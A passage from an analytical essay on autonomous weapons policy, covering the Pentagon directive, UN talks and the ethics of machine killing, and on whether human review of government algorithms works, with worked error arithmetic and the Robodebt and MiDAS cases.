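The risk that the threat fails makes bluffing look even more attractive. Suppose a leader values the captured territory at 1 and a nuclear exchange at −1,000, and automation raises the chance that NATO backs down from 50% to 59%. Those nine percentage points add 0.09 to the leader's expected gain. In the other 41% of cases, NATO intervenes and the machine launches, for an expected loss of 410. A leader who had kept control could have chosen not to launch. Pretending to have automated the launch would bring the same 0.09 without that loss, as long as NATO believed it.

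The experiments are therefore better evidence that a leader might claim to have automated nuclear weapons than that automating them would be wise. An automated nuclear threat works only if the leader appears to have given up the power to reverse the decision, so the features that would make it safer also make it less convincing.

### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

Commanders choose targets under the law of war and their orders, and leave many of these choices to officers and crews. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets out how much of the choice three kinds of weapon may make. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but a person can stop it. Other autonomous weapons need no further human action once activated. People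 often describe the person's position as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

The directive bans none of them. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends a drone to attack tanks in one valley for one hour could arguably have exercised that judgement by choosing the valley and the hour. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask for further instructions. This is approval in advance, like the president's rule in January, but the situation has much less time to change.

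Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the military puts them into service. This requirement does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, certain non-lethal weapons for use against equipment, or supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles.

The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or officials had granted waivers. Congress has since required notification within 30 days of any waiver, including the reason, the weapon involved and how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA's summary of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section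 1061*.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover the system that struck X's power stations. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

The US directive on autonomous weapons covers only weapons, so it probably excludes Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to analyse images and other intelligence and pick out possible targets. US forces reportedly used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. As long as people approve the strikes, Maven only supports decisions, although it can increase the number of targets a staff prepares in a day. A program that proposes hundreds of targets to an officer may therefore need no senior review under the directive, even though the strictest American rules apply to a drone that selects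 one tank by itself.

### Pressure to change the rules

The directive came under pressure in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about the same issue. Anthropic said it would not support weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with OpenAI.

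In June President Trump signed a memorandum that told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and required the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks to American and allied forces and asked what the Pentagon would do if the new version shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement.

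The Senate's armed services committee tried to put part of the policy into law. The bill it approved on 10 June stressed human judgement and ultimate human responsibility but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The bill does not explain what human judgement would involve. A legal duty to exercise "judgement" is hard to enforce if both the commander who picks a valley and the one who approves every shot can claim to have met it. Limits on time, area and kinds of target would be easier to check.

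### Two more years of talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, after more than ten years of talks, the members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The final text leaves open whether any rules will be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

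The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. Some observers and former officers want a separate process that a single country could not block. Such a process could produce a stricter treaty, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the largest arms producers might not join.

The talks are about weapons that identify and attack targets. They would do little about AI that advises a government on whether to go to war, a subject that Erskine and Miller consider neglected.

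### Dignity, responsibility and error

Many who want autonomous weapons banned object to machines killing people even if the machines rarely make mistakes. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued from human dignity, in outline, that killing is permissible only if whoever decides on it understands that a human life is at stake. On this view, a machine does not understand this, so it wrongs the people it selects and kills, including soldiers whom the law of war allows an enemy to kill.

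Heller (2023) describes a related claim, that a combatant who decides to kill must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice, which a machine can't do. He replies that critics of autonomous weapons imagine an idealised human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers may be exhausted, frightened or angry, and many, such as artillery crews firing at coordinates, never see the people they kill.

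A defender of the dignity argument can answer that somebody chose those coordinates knowing that people were there, but the commander who sends a drone into the valley may know that too. The argument is therefore strongest when users cannot foresee whom a weapon will attack, as with a drone that searches a city for anyone who looks like a fighter. It does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, and the directive treats that kind of weapon more leniently.

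The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, in which nobody may be answerable for some of their decisions. In his view, a country can fight a war justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it.

The gap is narrower than it first appears, because a commander who uses a weapon in a crowded street after reading that it often confuses civilians with fighters is responsible for the result. The difficult case is an error that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Nobody is guilty of a crime when a soldier makes an honest and reasonable mistake either, but investigators can at least question the soldier and judge whether the mistake was reasonable. After a weapon's error, the commander, the testers and the supplier can each blame the others. The Pentagon's senior review helps because named officials approve the weapon. A waiver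 removes some of those approvals as well as a safety check.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, follows the philosopher Michael Walzer in arguing that even a justified decision to kill leaves a moral burden, which must stay with the people who made the decision. He adds that leaders may also be at fault if they refuse to use AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots might obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because a robot does not fear for its life and so can wait until it is sure of its target.

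Suppose soldiers hit civilians by mistake in 10 of every 100 strikes, and an autonomous weapon does so in 6. Someone who still insists on soldiers on grounds of dignity has to justify the four extra mistakes to the victims' families, who might well have preferred the machine. The survey participants who changed their minds when they learned that the piloted drone was more dangerous to civilians seem to have reasoned this way.

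But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. If the weapon finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 1,000 strikes where soldiers would have carried out 100, the army might make 60 mistaken strikes instead of 10. Some of the extra strikes might shorten the war and save lives, which would have to count in the weapon's favour. An army that defends an autonomous weapon by citing its lower error rate should therefore also have to estimate how many more strikes it will carry out with the weapon.

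## Does requiring human review keep a decision in human hands?

Governments often promise that a person will check the work of automated systems that could do serious harm. This review keeps the decision in human hands only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to decide differently. To be worthwhile, it must also correct more mistakes than it introduces, which is difficult when the system is usually right. Few rules that require human review also require proof that it meets either condition.

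### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. National law can also permit automated decisions if it protects the people affected, which is how Germany can automate tax assessments.

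The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has made it harder to use the word "solely" as a way around the ban, which an agency could try by paying somebody to click "approve" on every case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down an applicant known as OQ, SCHUFA maintained that it had only supplied a score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score led to refusal almost every time, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

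The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. According to another firm, Michalsons, the case then went back to Germany for a ruling on whether a national exemption covered credit scores.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that refuses nearly everyone whom an outside program scores as high-risk, even if a caseworker signs each refusal. But the court set no percentage for "strongly", so an agency can't easily tell when its caseworkers rely too much on a score.

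The European Commission wants to change Article 22 by moving away from its general ban and making automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, writes in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member governments, appeared to drop this change. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027. The existing article remains in force until the institutions agree on a text.

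### Rules written for AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard an output or stop the system. High-risk systems include many that judge eligibility for public benefits. Suppliers must also help overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, a provision quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to examine every case.

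Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The Council adopted the change on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to benefits systems and other uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

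*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets rules for US federal agencies. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to government services. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a system, so the memo avoids the loophole in Europe's rule, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency can still argue that the reviewer's own assessment is the principal basis for the decision.

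Agencies that use high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices. They must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer timely human review and appeals where appropriate, and let the public give feedback. Agencies had a year to document their compliance and must stop using any system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices but must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency normally has to publish a summary of it.

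The memo exempts national security systems and gives the public no enforceable rights. Its definition of AI also leaves out software that follows only rules written by people, so New Zealand's automated benefit reviews and Robodebt would probably fall outside it. A simple program can therefore stop a family's income without triggering any of the seven practices, although other laws would still apply.

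### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021) makes the most sustained criticism of such rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining it.

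Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. Some follow bad advice, as in the experiments on automation bias. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct about three times as often as they were. Others override good advice, and American judges have often detained defendants whom a risk score recommended releasing. Staff are also poorly matched to the job, because agencies ask them to catch the mistakes of an algorithm adopted for outperforming them.

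Green also argues that ineffective review does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

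Review can also move blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The software's suppliers and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief called the detective work "sloppy". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had put the system into use.

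Green's first claim is the easier one to dispute. He himself cites a 2020 study of a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues found that staff overrode many wrong scores. Grimon and Mills later estimated that child protection workers with a similar tool did better than the algorithm alone would have. In both places, the workers could read details of the report that the score did not capture. A reviewer who sees only the facts the program used has much less to add.

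*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight works only if overseers have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and intentions that suit the role. An official with a quota of 200 approvals a day may have the power to change the outcome but lack the other three. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses the problem mainly by placing duties on the supplier, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that over-reliance also has causes in the workplace, which the supplier doesn't control.

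These replies do little to weaken Green's argument about blame. Even a skilled reviewer did not choose the system, and good review could make an unjust system harder to remove. Green wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way, and then to get approval from the public or an elected body. Under his proposal, a trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In other cases, people should decide, using the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

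His alternative has a similar weakness, though. A city council can approve a report it doesn't understand, and officials can then cite the vote as proof that the system is safe. But the council and the agency's leaders would at least have to answer for the choice.

### A thousand cases a day

Human review can leave the number of errors almost unchanged. Suppose a program decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers check every decision. They catch 40% of the errors, so they correct 20 and miss 30. They also wrongly overturn 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19 errors. That leaves 49 wrong decisions, one fewer than without review.

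| Share of errors caught | Errors that remain | Errors added | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 19 | 69 |
| 20% | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| 40% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 80% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 100% | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Review breaks even when reviewers catch 38% of the 50 errors, because they then correct 19 wrong decisions and overturn 19 correct ones. If they catch fewer, the department is paying for reviews that add more errors than they remove. Preventing a wrongful overturn helps as much as catching an error. If the reviewers still caught 40% of the errors but overturned only 1% of correct decisions, about 40 claims would be wrong after review.

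The result also depends on the program's error rate. If the program is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewers correct four of its ten errors and add about 20, which raises the total from ten to 26. If it is wrong in 20% of cases, they correct 80 errors and add 16, which cuts the total from 200 to 136. Review therefore helps most when the program is so inaccurate that, as Green would point out, the department probably shouldn't be using it.

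Reviewers also need time. Ten people working seven hours a day would have about four minutes for each claim. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, reviewers who must approve every case end up rubber-stamping as volume rises. Ten reviewers who approved everything would add no errors, but they would correct none of the existing 50 and would still have to be paid.

It makes more sense to review the cases where mistakes are common or do the most harm. Suppose the program refuses 200 of the 1,000 claims, and 30 of its 50 errors are wrongful refusals. Reviewers who check only the refusals correct 12 of those 30 and wrongly overturn about three valid refusals, leaving 41 claims wrong. This leaves fewer errors than full review and takes a fifth of the work, but nobody catches the 20 wrongful payments.

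The same figures show why it is hard to tell real review from a formality. The reviewers in the first example change 39 decisions, so they agree with the program 96.1% of the time, while perfect reviewers would agree 95% of the time. A court deciding whether officials "draw strongly" on a program would learn very little from that difference. It would learn more from how often reviewers catch errors planted among their cases.

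### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had used software for years to compare benefit records with tax records. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* explains that Robodebt removed the human oversight. The Department of Human Services delegated to a program the decision to treat a mismatch in the records as a debt.

The program divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate their income in each fortnight. If the estimate was higher than the income the person had reported, the program could raise a debt automatically, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and claimed benefits for the other half. The program would average her A$13,000 over the year and calculate that she had earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, even though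 she had correctly reported no income for those fortnights.

A wage that varied over the year was enough to cause this error. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published by The Conversation and written by an expert who prepared a report for the official inquiry, notes that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

Several people and bodies could have stopped the Robodebt scheme. From its start in July 2015, officials could have refused to raise debts by a method that broke the Social Security Act. Ministers could have suspended it when it came under heavy public criticism in late 2016. A tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging, and oversight agencies held several inquiries, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice,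 requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling applied only to the person who had appealed. Some people were too ill or distressed to answer the department's letters.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. It settled a class action the next year and reduced the averaged debts to zero, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, while Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The commission's 2023 report made 57 recommendations, including a body to monitor automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

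Putting a reviewer back at the end of the process might not have prevented much of this. An official who asked for payslips would have exposed the error, but one who only checked that the program had averaged correctly would have approved the student's debt.

### MiDAS

The $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went online in October 2013. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency let it decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently and impose penalties, which could reach tens of thousands of dollars. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that, because of a fault in importing data, the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

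MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment claims system, had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015. Managers at the state unemployment agency could have had staff check a sample in the first month, but they let the system decide cases alone for nearly two years. The people it accused could appeal. But according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had not notified people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

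The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. An audit the following February found that appeals had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings. Innocent people may be more likely to appeal, so this doesn't establish the 92% error rate that Open Minds suggests. But the state then reviewed more than 20,000 of the automatic decisions and found 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and that figure doesn't depend on who appealed.

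Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That was about half the error rate of the automatic decisions, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged yearly income, and staff had evidently not questioned the method.

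### What else could catch the errors

Testing before use is the best-supported way to catch errors this large. An official who checked a random 50 of MiDAS's automatic fraud findings would have found about 46 that were wrong. Robodebt would have failed a comparison with a few hundred sets of payslips. Rare errors are much harder to find. If an error affects one case in 1,000, an agency needs about 3,000 test cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

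The test should also include the people who will use the system. None of the policies Green surveyed required agencies to test how well staff worked with an algorithm before adopting it. The American memo requires testing of the AI and training for its operators, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The trial by Grimon and Mills shows that workers and a tool can be tested together.

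Appeals to a person with power to overturn the decision clearly corrected individual errors in both scandals. They are also efficient, because people who know they are innocent bring the likely errors forward. Suppose half of the 30 wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 15 whom the program rightly refused. A tribunal that catches 80% of the errors corrects 12 in only 30 hearings, as many as the reviewers corrected by checking all 200 refusals. If only one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants appeals, the tribunal corrects two or three errors.

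An appeal also comes after the payments have stopped, and winning it doesn't change the program. A legislature could make appeals more useful by requiring an agency to suspend automatic decisions when too many are overturned on appeal. If most of the first 200 appeals succeed, the agency has good reason to stop the program before it makes another 20,000 decisions.

People need to know the reasons for a decision to appeal it. A second Michigan audit found that the agency had to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A useful reason states the assumption behind the decision. The Australian student would have known what to dispute if she had been told "we assumed you earned the same amount every fortnight" rather than "our records show a discrepancy". The evidence on explanations for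 reviewers is much less favourable. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people judge an algorithm's output and sometimes led them to trust wrong advice more.

The case for expiry dates is plausible, but neither scandal tested it. If the authority for Robodebt had lapsed every two years, ministers would have had to defend it to Parliament in mid-2017, after months of criticism. But renewal can become routine, especially if the official who granted an exemption also renews it, as American chief AI officers do with waivers. Expiry dates would be more useful to a legislature if the agency had to publish its error rates and appeal results before each vote.

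An agency needs trained staff in reserve to make the other safeguards usable, because if it can't decide claims without its program, it will find reasons to keep the program running. An agency can take work back, as Michigan did when it returned fraud decisions to trained staff in 2015, but it may be slow to repair the damage. Twenty-one months later, Michigan still had to review about 13,500 of the 28,000 staff-assisted cases.

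If a claim takes 20 minutes, five reserve staff can decide about 100 of the 1,000 daily claims themselves before seeing the program's answers. Green reports that making a preliminary decision first can improve how people use an algorithm's advice. Each disagreement would point to a possible mistake by the program or the staff, and the department would have about 2,000 comparisons a month. Five people could not replace the program immediately, but they could take over the most urgent claims and train others to do the rest.
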